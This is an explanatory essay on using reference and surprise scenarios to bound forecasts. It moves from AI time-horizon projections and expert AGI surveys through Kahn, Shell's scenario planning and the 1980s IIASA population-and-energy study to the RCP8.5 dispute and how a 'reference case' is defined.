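# Using reference and surprise scenarios to bound forecasts of AI capability and adoption

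## Forecasts, projections and scenarios

Some long-range studies publish a reference scenario, built from conventional expectations, and several surprise scenarios, which are deliberately unconventional. Together, they show how far events might depart from what most people expect. Researchers developed the method in the 1980s for population, energy and agriculture, where trends run for decades. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) also need it, but their trends are much shorter and less steady.

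A planner in a health ministry or police force who has to prepare in late 2026 for the AI of 2030 needs a range, with a reason for each end, rather than a single figure. Informed people disagree about where the middle of that range lies and how wide it should be.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows how widely forecasts vary. In April and May 2026 the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting contests). One question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the survey defined as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100,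 that such a system exists. Assuming they do agree, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065, a span of 26 years. For a nearer milestone, AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success, the median dates were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

Individual forecasters also revise their timelines. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks several of them. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

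### Four terms and one example

Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because people compare different kinds of statement. A single measurement can illustrate the main kinds. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, records how long software tasks take skilled people. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in that human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. The horizon depends a good deal on the success rate chosen. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, puts the best horizon of February 2026 at 12 hours for 50 per cent success. At 80 per cent success, the figure two months later was 1.5 hours.

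A *forecast* is a statement of what will happen, usually with a probability. "A 50 per cent chance of an eight-hour horizon, at 80 per cent success, by 2030" is a forecast, and later evidence can count against it, sometimes quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts how long the 80 per cent horizon would be at the end of 2026, and their median answer was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so a single measurement already showed most of the growth that the experts expected for the whole year.

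A *projection* is a calculation of what follows if stated assumptions hold. For example, if the horizon is three hours in May 2026 and doubles every six months, it will reach 768 hours, or about nineteen working weeks, by May 2030. The publisher vouches for the arithmetic but takes no position on whether the horizon will double every six months.

A *variant* is a high or low version of a projection or scenario, with different inputs but the same structure. Demographers have long worked this way. In a discussion recorded in *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), the sociologist Daniel Bell noted that they usually give a high, a low and a middle range under different assumptions. In the AI example, the only input to vary is the doubling time.

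| Doubling time | Doublings, May 2026 to May 2030 | Horizon in May 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4 | 48 hours (six working days) |
| 6 months | 8 | 768 hours (about 19 working weeks) |
| 3 months | 16 | 196,608 hours (about 98 working years) |

The high variant, in the three-month row, continues the recent pace of growth. According to the figures in *AI Scenarios 2030*, the 50 per cent horizon grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a factor of 180, or a doubling roughly every three months. After only four years, the high variant is 4,096 times as large as the low one, though the number probably stops being meaningful long before it reaches 98 years of work.

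The median expert was forecasting a marked slowdown. To get from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to eight hours in 2030, the horizon would have to double every year and a half to two years, which is slower than even the low variant of the projection. There may have been good reasons to expect this, but the slowdown is not obvious from the date 2030 alone.

A *scenario* is a coherent account of one path into the future, in words, numbers or both. In one possible scenario for the same measurement, horizons double every six months until 2028. Then an unattended AI agent corrupts the records of a large bank, insurers stop covering firms that let agents work alone for more than a day, and developers turn to making short tasks cheap and reliable. In 2030 the best horizon is about two working weeks, but hardly any firms use it. The account sets out a sequence of causes, and a reader can object to any step.

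Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, traces scholarly complaints about the word "scenario" back to 1991. *The current state of scenario development* (2007) objects to calling every description of an alternative future a scenario, when a narrower use would keep the word for stories. Stefan Anderberg, in a chapter of Toth, Hizsnyik and Clark (1989), *Scenarios of Socioeconomic Development for Studies of Global Environmental Change*, adds that some authors use the word for a path and others only for the state of the world at its end. He also reports a more useful distinction between sets of scenarios that change the trends in key factors, such as population or energy use, and sets that change the assumptions about how the world works. A set that changes only the trends consists of variants, even if its authors call them scenarios.

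Scenarios do not have to include probabilities. The Government Office for Science assigns no likelihoods to its scenarios and insists that they are not predictions. This makes them hard to judge right or wrong afterwards, unlike forecasts.

### Capability, adoption and take-off

The bank story separates *capability*, which is what AI systems can do, from *adoption*, which is how widely and intensively people and organisations use them. People often treat the two as one. *AI Scenarios 2030* treats them as separate uncertainties. Two of its five scenarios share the same slowdown in capability, but adoption is limited in one and significant in the other. The 2026 edition also separates the effect on jobs from adoption, since a tool can spread widely without displacing many workers.

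Capability and adoption are measured differently and need not grow at the same rate. Weekly users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, rose from roughly 200 million in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025. This fourfold rise is fast, but user numbers are limited by population, while a time horizon has no such limit. Which quantity matters more depends on the planner. A police force worried about cyberattacks has to watch capability, because a few criminals with a strong system can do a lot of harm. A health ministry deciding how many radiologists to train cares mostly about what hospitals will actually use.

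*Take-off* is a period in which capability grows much faster than before, usually because AI speeds up AI research. In the time-horizon example, a steady doubling every six months is growth without take-off, which requires the doubling time to fall. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, starting from six months, the successive periods would be 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on. These periods would never total more than twelve months, so the formula implies unlimited growth within a year. Physical or economic limits would intervene well before that, but the example shows why a range based on steady doubling does not account for take-off.

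People reading the same measurements disagree about AI's future effects. Some see reason to expect an economic transformation once AI can automate AI research, while others doubt that the effects would be nearly as dramatic. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute because of this disagreement. The survey covered eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters.

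### Kahn and Wack

Herman Kahn, an American physicist and nuclear strategist who helped found the Hudson Institute, did the most to bring scenarios from military planning into the study of the future. In 1967, Kahn and Anthony Wiener, his colleague there, defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events for "focusing attention on causal processes and decision points".

In their paper in *Toward the Year 2000*, they looked thirty-three years ahead. They listed thirteen long-term trends that seemed likely to continue, including population growth and the spread of industry, and projected population, output and other quantities to match. They called the result a "surprise-free" projection, one that seems "less surprising than any other specific possibility". This is a modest claim, because any particular future is improbable over thirty-three years, and the surprise-free one is only the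 least improbable of many. The projection also differs from simple extrapolation because it drew on the evidence and theory that shaped expectations at the time. A "naïve" continuation of current tendencies gave a world population of about 7.2 billion in 2000, while the surprise-free figure was 6.4 billion.

Kahn and Wiener did not expect their standard world to come true. They listed events since 1900 that forecasters in 1900 or 1933 would probably have missed, including the First World War, the fall of five major dynasties and the Great Depression. They thought that a third of a century without many surprises would itself be very surprising. Yet they put hardly any surprises into the eight "canonical variations" they built around the standard world. The variations stayed fairly close to it, and even the most troubled ones contained no large central war. This is odd, because Hudson Institute's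 *The Use of Scenarios*, a passage from their book *The Year 2000*, urges analysts not to confine themselves to the plausible, since history tends to produce events that most observers would have found implausible.

Pierre Wack took up Kahn's idea at Royal Dutch/Shell's French company and later ran scenario planning for the whole group. Wack (1985) describes in *Scenarios* how the first attempt failed. His team combined two obvious uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market, into four scenarios that did not help anyone make decisions. Shell's top managers also found a set of global scenarios from 1971 unhelpful.

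The team then studied what each oil producer stood to gain. No country had both ample reserves and an ample capacity to spend the revenue. Saudi Arabia could pump far more oil, but the extra revenue would sit unspent and lose value to inflation. Iran could spend the money but would run down its reserves. Both therefore had reason to limit output and seek higher prices, at a time when demand was climbing fast. In September 1972 Wack's team showed managers one family of scenarios in which supply broke down and another in which it did not. One scenario in the second family depended on what the team called three miracles: large oil finds in every province at once, producers happy to exhaust their reserves for the benefit of consumers, and no crisis requiring spare capacity.

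Shell's planners anticipated the oil shock but expected it in 1975, when a price renegotiation was due. It came in the autumn of 1973. Wack, who ran the scenario exercise, estimated that no more than a third of the group's critical decision centres had been acting on the warning. This is the best-known evidence for scenario planning, but it deserves some caution because it is his account of a single company. It does not show that scenarios predict well, and according to Harvard Business Review (2013), which looks back on the Shell tradition, prediction was never really the aim.

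Shell's 1971 set of scenarios included a surprise-free one, taken almost entirely from the company's existing plans. Wack thought such a scenario rarely happens, but that the set should still include it because managers who cannot find their own outlook in the set will reject the other scenarios.

### The complaint about smooth change

Most of the large quantitative studies of the 1970s and early 1980s included no sudden breaks in trend. William Clark, in the preface to Toth and colleagues, complained that virtually all existing work on long-term development left out the wars, depressions and plagues that have so influenced history. Ferenc Toth likewise argued that the population, energy and farming projections the group reviewed assumed smooth trends, although discontinuities are closer to the rule than the exception in the interaction between human development and the natural environment.

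The smoothness arises because modellers vary a few inputs, such as population or economic growth, and hold political systems, institutions and often technology roughly constant. High and low variants can then change the slope of the curve but cannot produce a sudden break in it. Different models may also agree closely because they share this structure, and such agreement is weak evidence that the real range is narrow. Wack gives the example of a major company in his own industry, oil, that was well respected for its forecasting. In 1978 it published a range for future world oil demand, and by 1984 actual demand was far outside it.

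The case against smooth projections is easy to overstate. Wack himself granted that forecasts are reasonably accurate more often than not, and he thought this was why people trust them too much. A conventional projection is also sometimes more accurate than an alarming one. In a discussion in *Toward the Year 2000*, Daniel Patrick Moynihan recalled the fear around 1961 that automation was about to eliminate jobs on a massive scale. Government statisticians saw no sign of this in their productivity figures, and they turned out to be right. A planner who rejected the conventional view in 1961 would have prepared for mass job losses that did not happen.

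Toth and colleagues, at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, kept the conventional future and added surprising ones to it. In this method, forecasters first describe the future that conventional expectations imply. They then describe several others that lie far outside its high and low variants, or differ from it in kind, each with a believable path from the present. They use the distance between the conventional future and the surprising ones as a rough guide to how wrong the conventional forecast could be, and test plans against the whole set.

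Measuring how far a surprise scenario departs from a reference scenario requires a stable reference. The population and energy studies of the 1980s based theirs on trends that had lasted decades. The time horizon of AI systems, however, could reach six working days or ninety-eight working years in 2030, depending on a single assumption about its growth rate. It is unclear whether reference and surprise scenarios can still bound forecasts when the underlying trend is unsteady.

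## The 1980s study that paired a conventional future with surprising ones

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) made its scenarios for other researchers to use. Its environment programme studied large, slow problems such as acid rain and greenhouse gases. Researchers modelling these problems over a century have to assume how many people there will be, what fuels they will burn and how much land they will farm. Toth and colleagues set out to supply such figures for 1975 to 2075, and they meant the surprise scenarios for exploring the "outer limits" of environmental change.

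### Building the reference

In the summer of 1985, eighteen visiting graduate students and some project staff reviewed fifteen well-known studies of population, energy and agriculture. They mainly wanted to know which ones an environmental modeller could use, and few were suitable. Population projections usually ran for 75 to 100 years, but only two of the energy models extended that far, and no agricultural study went past 2010.

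The reviewers also found that the projections fell within fairly narrow ranges. Projected growth in world farm output between 1980 and 2000 ranged from 43 to 80 per cent, so the highest figure for 2000 was only about a quarter above the lowest. The US government's *Global 2000 Report* included optimistic and pessimistic alternatives with different population growth, incomes, weather and oil prices, but even their results were similar.

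Studies that projected similar totals could still disagree widely about other outcomes. The agricultural model MOIRA projected about 20 per cent more food than the UN Food and Agriculture Organization did, yet nearly three times as much hunger. The UN study compared each country's food supply with a nutritional norm, while MOIRA's builders asked what each income group could afford to buy.

Stefan Anderberg of the University of Lund led the work of combining this material into one scenario. The team preferred separate models of each sector to a single "world model" because the links between sectors in a world model tended to be obscure. Anderberg took population from a study by Nathan Keyfitz and colleagues, and energy from the base case of a model by Jae Edmonds and John Reilly. He had no century-long study of agriculture, so for most of the century the "conventional wisdom" on farming was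 the opinion of the IIASA group that had reviewed the shorter studies.

In the resulting reference scenario, world population levels off at 10 billion by 2075. The rate of energy use rises from about 8 terawatts (trillion watts) to 48, and farm output almost quadruples. Coal becomes as dominant as oil was in 1975, and fossil fuels still supply 80 per cent of energy, down from 90. Political and economic systems and the ranking of rich and poor regions stay basically the same. The average North American uses 28.5 kilowatts in 2075, three times the 1975 level, while the average South Asian uses 0.8.

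Anderberg called the farming figures very optimistic, since they would require large-scale desalination and recycling of nutrients, and acknowledged that small changes in fuel prices would alter the mix of fuels considerably. He also left out any effect of environmental damage on the economy, because estimating the damage was a task for the studies that would use the scenario. This omission is reasonable for an input to environmental models, but it is one more reason not to treat the result as a forecast. Anderberg thought it did not matter whether the reference scenario proved too high or too low, as long as people could believe it possible.

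### Working backwards from 2075

In January 1986, IIASA and the Swedish Council for Planning and Coordination of Research brought together twenty scholars, in fields from history to ecology, for a week outside Stockholm. The geographers Torsten Hägerstrand and Robert Kates led the meeting. After a briefing on the reference scenario, the participants agreed on surprising states of the world for 2075, and only then asked how the world might get there.

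Most projections start from the present, so they reach only the futures that current trends lead to. Starting from a possible future and working backward removes that restriction, but the results depend heavily on which futures the participants think of.

The participants chose two end states: a world economy centred on Asia, and a world of 20 billion people, which was more than any demographer expected. They left a third, called "The Big ?", for each group to define. Three groups then wrote histories leading to these end states, using "as few miracles as possible" and focusing on Europe and South Asia. On the last day they compared and revised their histories. Svedin and Aniansson edited the results as *Surprising Futures* (1987), and Anderberg combined the competing histories into three scenarios.

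In the *Big Shift*, South and East Asia become the centre of the world economy. Rajiv Gandhi, India's prime minister at the time of the workshop, reforms taxes and administration, opens the economy to markets and spends heavily on research. In 2001 the rich countries concede better terms of trade, and in return the developing countries promise drastic action on population growth. A series of nuclear accidents, the worst in France, ends nuclear power almost everywhere except South Asia and the Soviet Union. Europe has an ageing population, uncompetitive industries and quarrelling interest groups. By 2075 it is something of a museum, with a major tourism industry that draws many of its visitors from the Chinese and Indian middle classes.

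Anderberg used historical examples to answer the objection that poor countries could hardly grow fast while their richest customers stagnated. France, Germany and the United States had all protected their industries and relied mainly on their own large markets while they industrialised. India and China, with far more people, might do the same.

In the *Big Load*, population keeps growing. In the 2010s, a male contraceptive pill that has been on sale in Africa and Asia for more than ten years is found to have permanent effects in tropical heat, and the scandal makes family planning impossible across the developing world. Europeans start having more children. Migrants pour into Siberia, Canada, Africa and Australia, and their conflicts grow into a Seven Years' War, from 2043 to 2050. A world government with limited powers follows. Cheap solar cells and "green cropping", which means harvesting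 grain before it ripens, then allow living standards to rise. Anderberg borrowed part of the reasoning from the economist Ester Boserup, who argued that pressure on resources pushes people to farm more intensively and to innovate. If she was right, a crowded world could also be fairly prosperous.

The *Rurban Arcadian Drift* came from the open question ("rurban" joins "rural" and "urban"). In 1997 a mutated laboratory virus called Greatpox spreads through the world's big cities. Trade and the monetary system collapse, famine follows, and by 2000 the world has lost about a billion people. The industrial countries suffer most because their farms and cities depend on complicated supply systems. Their survivors settle in self-reliant small towns and close most of the universities, and the only sciences left in the North are literary criticism, astrology and the study of magic. The South recovers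 sooner and grows quickly, helped by cheap energy and less competition for resources. By 2075 hardly anyone takes an interest in global problems.

### From stories to numbers

A story about Greatpox has to be converted into quantities, such as tonnes and terawatts, before an environmental model can use it. Toth and colleagues thought the histories were useful for the pattern of population, energy and farming they implied, and that the particular political events in them mattered little.

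Anderberg began with the reference figures and asked how each history would change them. He checked the new figures against recent studies and, where they did not fit, changed either the figures or the history. He repeated these steps several times, and specialists and likely users criticised the results at another workshop. The rule was to keep growth rates, migration, fuel use and the spread of new technology within what experts considered possible, and to flag anything near or beyond that limit.

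| Scenario | Population in 2075 | Energy use in 2075, as a multiple of 1975 | Energy use per person in 2075 | Share of energy used in the South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 10 billion | about 6 | 4.8 kW | about 40% |
| Big Shift | 8 billion | 5 | about 5 kW | about two-thirds |
| Big Load | 20 billion | 12 | about 4.9 kW | less than half |
| Rurban Arcadian Drift | 6.8 billion | 3.7 | about 4.5 kW | 80–85% |

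The South here means Latin America, Africa and most of Asia. The study gives the population in the Rurban Arcadian Drift as 6.8 billion in its summaries but 6.4 billion in one later passage. The per-person figures for the Big Load and the Rurban Arcadian Drift follow from the other columns and a 1975 total of about 8.2 terawatts.

Most of the flagged exceptions are in the Big Load. Farmland grows by 50 per cent and irrigated land by 180 per cent, both far above what most analysts thought possible. South Asian crop yields rise by 1.8 per cent a year for a century, which no region had ever achieved. Anderberg also doubted that the world could burn fossil fuels at the 2075 rate for much longer. The Big Shift has a smaller problem of the same kind, since it requires South Asia to irrigate nearly all of its remaining irrigable land.

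Even so, the Big Load is a cautious extreme. Chadwick, Munn and Amann (1994), in *The Biosphere and Humanity*, describe a much bolder exercise from the same institute. In 1978 Cesare Marchetti examined a world of a trillion people, fifty times as many as in the Big Load, with two-thirds of them living in floating towns. He concluded that technology could support them indefinitely. A reader can learn something about physical limits from Marchetti's study, but would probably not plan a power station around its figures. The 1980s IIASA scenarios were meant for people who might use them for that kind of planning.

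In the Big Load, world energy use rises by about 2.5 per cent a year, a rate consistent with the twentieth century, and population growth slows from about 2 per cent a year to 1.2. In the reference, energy use rises by about 1.8 per cent a year. Over a hundred years, the difference of 0.7 percentage points is enough to make energy use in 2075 double that in the reference. A scenario can therefore end far from the reference without anything extraordinary happening in a typical year, if it lasts long enough.

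Nobody attached a probability to any of these totals. Ted Munn, an environmental scientist at the University of Toronto, complained in 1992 that people who modelled complex social systems did not provide 95 per cent confidence limits for their results. A reader cannot tell from the difference between 48 terawatts and the Big Load's 98 whether the higher figure has a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-thousand chance.

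### What the surprises left alone

Energy use per person in 2075 is nearly the same in all four scenarios, between about 4.5 and 5 kilowatts, or a little more than twice the 1975 level. The wide range in world energy use therefore comes almost entirely from population. None of the scenarios has 10 billion people each using half or twice as much energy. The most likely reason is that Anderberg adapted all three sets of numbers from the same reference. A planner who took 3.7 to 12 as the full range for energy would have overlooked how much use per person could vary.

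The Big Shift does not widen that range, which would still run from the Rurban Arcadian Drift to the Big Load without it. Its world total of about 41 terawatts is close to the reference figure of 48. Its population of 8 billion is not extreme either, since the conventional studies the team reviewed had world population levelling off at between about 8 and 15 billion.

The Big Shift scenario hardly changes the world's total energy use from the reference, but it changes who uses the energy. In the reference, Europe's consumption rises from 2.5 terawatts in 1975 to 11.4 in 2075. In the Big Shift, it reaches only a little over 3 terawatts, 30 per cent above the 1975 level. A European electricity company would have found only the plague scenario more alarming.

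The environmental importance of the shift depends on the pollutant. Carbon dioxide stays in the air long enough to spread around the globe, so it matters little where people burn the coal. Acid rain falls within a region, so moving industry from Europe to Asia moves the damage too. The mix of fuels also changes, which the world total doesn't show. Fossil fuels supply about 60 per cent of energy in the Big Shift and 80 per cent in the reference scenario, and the world burns roughly a third less of them.

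### The scenarios at their halfway point

The year 2025 was the midpoint of the scenarios' century. The study has reference populations in that year for four of its eight regions.

| Region | Population in 1975 | Reference scenario for 2025 | Actual population in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 832 million | 2,091 million | about 2,050 million |
| Africa and the Near East | 541 million | 1,631 million | about 1,900 million |
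| Latin America | 322 million | 785 million | about 670 million |
| North America | 237 million | 324 million | about 385 million |

The actual figures are approximate, partly because the regions' borders are debatable. For the four regions together, the reference was about 4 per cent too low. The South Asian figure was close to right, and the other three were each off by roughly 15 per cent, but these errors partly cancelled in the total. North America grew faster than in the reference, largely because of immigration. Anderberg had assumed that rising incomes and population control would discourage large-scale migration everywhere.

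The world had about 8.2 billion people in 2025. That already exceeds the Big Shift's final population, so the total would have to fall slightly over the next fifty years to match it. The Big Load has so far overestimated growth. Anderberg drew its population as roughly a straight line from 6 billion in 2000 to 20 billion in 2075, which would put 2025 at about 10.7 billion.

The conventional view was also close on total world energy use, but its regional errors were larger. Steady growth from 1975 to the reference figure for 2075 would have brought world energy use to about 20 terawatts in 2025. Actual use was about 20 terawatts, give or take one depending on how hydro, wind and solar power are counted.

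Europe, outside the former Soviet Union, now uses roughly as much energy as it did in 1975. If its use had grown steadily toward the reference scenario's figure, it would now be about twice as high. Even in the Big Shift, the scenario in which Europe declines, European energy use nearly doubles before peaking in the 2020s. Energy use per person in North America is slightly lower than in 1975, although the reference scenario has it on the way to tripling. Rich regions stayed rich without using more energy, an outcome that none of the four scenarios includes.

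China largely accounts for the missing energy and now uses more than 5 terawatts. On a steady path to the reference figure, all of East Asia would have been using only about 3.5 terawatts by 2025. The world total came out right because the overestimate for the West offset the underestimate for East Asia.

Asia's rise was thus the important change, and the study had classed it as a surprise. Anderberg wrote in his commentary on the reference scenario that he would have liked more balanced development between North and South but saw no sign of it in current trends. The Big Shift did include the move of economic weight to Asia, and a planner who read it in 1989 would have been better prepared than one who read only the reference scenario.

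The scenario deserves only partial credit, though. The workshop wrote its histories mainly about India, but China's rise came first. The scenario also has Asia growing through its home markets while the West stagnates, whereas China grew largely by selling to a West that was still getting richer. Anderberg was more accurate in expecting India and China to grow by loosening state control of business.

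Judging the scenarios on single events is harsher, and perhaps unfair, because the team put little weight on them. In the Big Shift, Rajiv Gandhi lives until 2014, but an assassin killed him in 1991. The scenario's great nuclear disaster happens in France, and the Soviet nuclear programme carries on, but three months after the workshop a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in the Soviet Union. The Big Load's central assumption has failed so far, but the scenario correctly has white rule in South Africa ending in the early 1990s. It also has a breakthrough in solar cells, but only after 2050, decades after cheap solar power actually arrived.

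None of the published scenarios includes the largest political surprise of the period, the dissolution of the Soviet Union in 1991, two years after the study came out. In the reference scenario, the Soviet Union is one of the eight regions, with 400 million people in 2075 and farm output five times the 1975 level. In the Big Shift, it signs a nuclear disarmament treaty in 2030 and still exists in the final decades, stagnating but wealthy. In the Big Load, it supplies much of Europe's food in 2075.

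At least one group at the workshop had come closer, with a scenario in which the Soviet Union ceased to be a European power by 2017, as Chadwick and colleagues report. Munn recalled that senior managers at IIASA, which the United States and the Soviet Union had helped to found, were not very enthusiastic about the report. Anderberg's combined version of the Big Shift includes only a milder event, in which the 2030 treaty ends what remained of both superpowers' influence in Europe.

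## What counts as a reference case

Readers judge every other scenario in a set by how far it departs from the reference case, so whoever writes the reference case must decide whose expectations count as conventional, as of what date, and for which quantity. Anderberg mixed several kinds of source in the IIASA reference scenario, but this did little harm because the conventional studies of the time mostly agreed.

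When the sources disagree, the author has to choose among them. The term "reference case" gives little guidance because it can mean the most likely future, the continuation of a trend, the continuation of present policy, or the median of expert opinion.

### One quantity, four answers

Suppose that AI systems in some country handle one million medical consultations without a doctor in 2026, and that the number has doubled every year since 2023. The law allows this only for repeat prescriptions, which account for four million consultations a year. Parliament is debating a change, and ten experts estimate the number of these consultations in 2030. Five expect parliament to allow it for minor infections too, and all five estimate six million. The other five expect parliament to lift the restriction altogether, and estimate 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 million.

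| Meaning of "reference case" | Calculation | Consultations in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation of present policy | AI handles every repeat prescription and nothing else | 4 million |
| Most likely future | The figure with the most support, if all ten experts are equally credible | 6 million |
| Median of expert opinion | Halfway between the fifth and sixth answers | 9 million |
| Continuation of the trend | Four more doublings | 16 million |

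All four calculations are correct, yet the highest result is four times the lowest. A scenario with 20 million consultations is five times the present-policy figure, a surprise by most standards, but only a quarter above the trend.

Each meaning has a weakness. The trend omits the law, which would stop growth in 2028. The median falls between two camps, at a number that none of the ten experts expects. The most likely future, which is roughly what Kahn and Wiener meant by "surprise-free", depends on how finely the author divides the possibilities. Six million has more support than any other single figure, but the range "between 12 and 20 million" has just as much.

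At the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the Department of Energy, a reference case usually assumes that present policy continues. The Reference case in the 2025 *Annual Energy Outlook*, published that April, assumes that the laws and regulations in force in December 2024 stay as they are. By April, a new administration had announced that it would reconsider some of the most important regulations, on power plants and vehicles. The assumption would be strange in a forecast, but the EIA's Reference case is meant to give legislators a fixed point from which to measure the effect of changing a law, whether or not that law is likely to survive.

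### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

Climate researchers argued for years over RCP8.5, a scenario that many readers took for the most likely future. It is the highest of four standard paths for greenhouse gases up to 2100, called representative concentration pathways (RCPs), which climate modellers adopted around 2010. The number in each name is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. RCP8.5 came from IIASA, where Riahi and colleagues (2011), in *RCP 8.5*, described a crowded world with slow income growth, modest gains in energy efficiency and no climate policy. It was near the top of the range of published scenarios without climate policy.

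Many scientific papers and news reports nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual". This was somewhat understandable, since the scenario assumed no new climate policy. But that assumption fits a wide range of futures, and most readers take "business as usual" to mean what will probably happen if nobody does anything special.

In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to presenting RCP8.5 as the likely outcome. RCP8.5 requires coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, which would exceed some estimates of recoverable reserves. It leads to nearly 5°C of warming by then, whereas Hausfather and Peters put the likely result of current policies at around 3°C. They still saw a use for RCP8.5 in exploring extreme risks, partly because warming could release more carbon from soils and permafrost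 than models project.

Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy replied later that year in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 per cent of the RCP8.5 figure, and that RCP8.5 was still the best match of the four pathways to mid-century under current and announced policies. Since carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, the running total matters more than any single year's emissions. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended heavily on land-use emissions, and that fossil-fuel emissions in RCP8.5 were well above the International Energy Agency's projections.

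Some of this dispute is about dates, since a pathway can be a decent guide to total emissions in 2050 but a poor one to coal use in 2100. Hausfather and Peters have the better case on the label itself, because a close match over fifteen years is weak evidence that coal use will rise fivefold.

The mistake affected estimates of the benefit of climate policy, because a study that measures the benefit from a 5°C world will find a larger one than a study that starts from 3°C. Using an extreme path as the reference also distorts a set of scenarios, because the ordinary future then looks like a pleasant surprise and scenario writers have less reason to look for anything worse.

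### Whether AI has a conventional wisdom

Climate researchers had at least a rough consensus about emissions, which RCP8.5 could misrepresent. For AI, surveys are the obvious place to look for a consensus. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the longest series, asking researchers who publish at leading AI conferences when machines will match people at everything.

One of its questions is about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another is about the *full automation of labour*, which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

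| Survey | Researchers taking part | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labour by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2016 figures for full automation come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts published the newest round in September 2026, and the Hungarian business newspaper Portfolio summarises it in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

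Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 per cent. These dates are therefore not quite the median researcher's answer, though people often call them that. The average curve from 2023 reached 10 per cent by 2027.

The date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years earlier in the year before October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The larger sample does not seem to explain the jump. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the original two gave very similar answers to the rest. For 32 specific tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry, the expected dates moved earlier by only one year on average.

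The way Grace and colleagues put the question affected the forecasts more than the year in which they asked it. The half of the researchers who were given probabilities and asked for years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the half who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. The thirteen-year shift between the surveys is still real, because both surveys mixed the two versions and even 34 years was less than the combined figure of 37 from 2022. But a reference date that depends this much on the form of the question is not very reliable.

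The gap between the two milestones is stranger still. If machines can do every task, it is hard to see which occupation would be left, yet the 2023 forecasts put full automation 69 years after HLMI, and the newest round put it 56 years after. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, treats full automation as also requiring economic deployment. The wording of the question rules out that requirement, but Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents assumed it anyway. They give two other possible reasons for the gap. Only the HLMI question says to assume that science continues without major disruption. The questions on full automation also begin with particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and picturing a robot surgeon may make people more cautious. Nobody has established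 which explanation is right.

The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 panel used a definition of AGI that leaves out physical work. Its median date for AGI was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance, so the experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40 per cent, and it does not reach 50 per cent until the late 2050s.

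AI Impacts' researchers gave an even chance of reaching the harder milestone, which includes physical tasks, by 2042. The panel gave a later date for an easier milestone, even though it answered more than a year later, after much further progress. Differences in definition cannot explain this, so either the two groups must hold different views or the wording must have strongly influenced their answers. A third group, volunteers for an online survey described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, expected faster progress, with a median of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task.

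Laboratory staff and the public disagree more than experts and superforecasters do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91 per cent of the Anthropic employees who responded, and 39 per cent of US adults, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults took part, all in August 2026. In a separate survey of 7,613 adults in September, 44 per cent expected this.

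TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of Anthropic's employees, and about the same share of the public, thought existing AI could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. Nine in ten employees expected this by 2027, against 38 per cent of the public. There is reason to discount the employees' optimism, since their company's value depends on expectations about AI, but they are also worth listening to because they see models before release. It is difficult to say how much weight each reason deserves.

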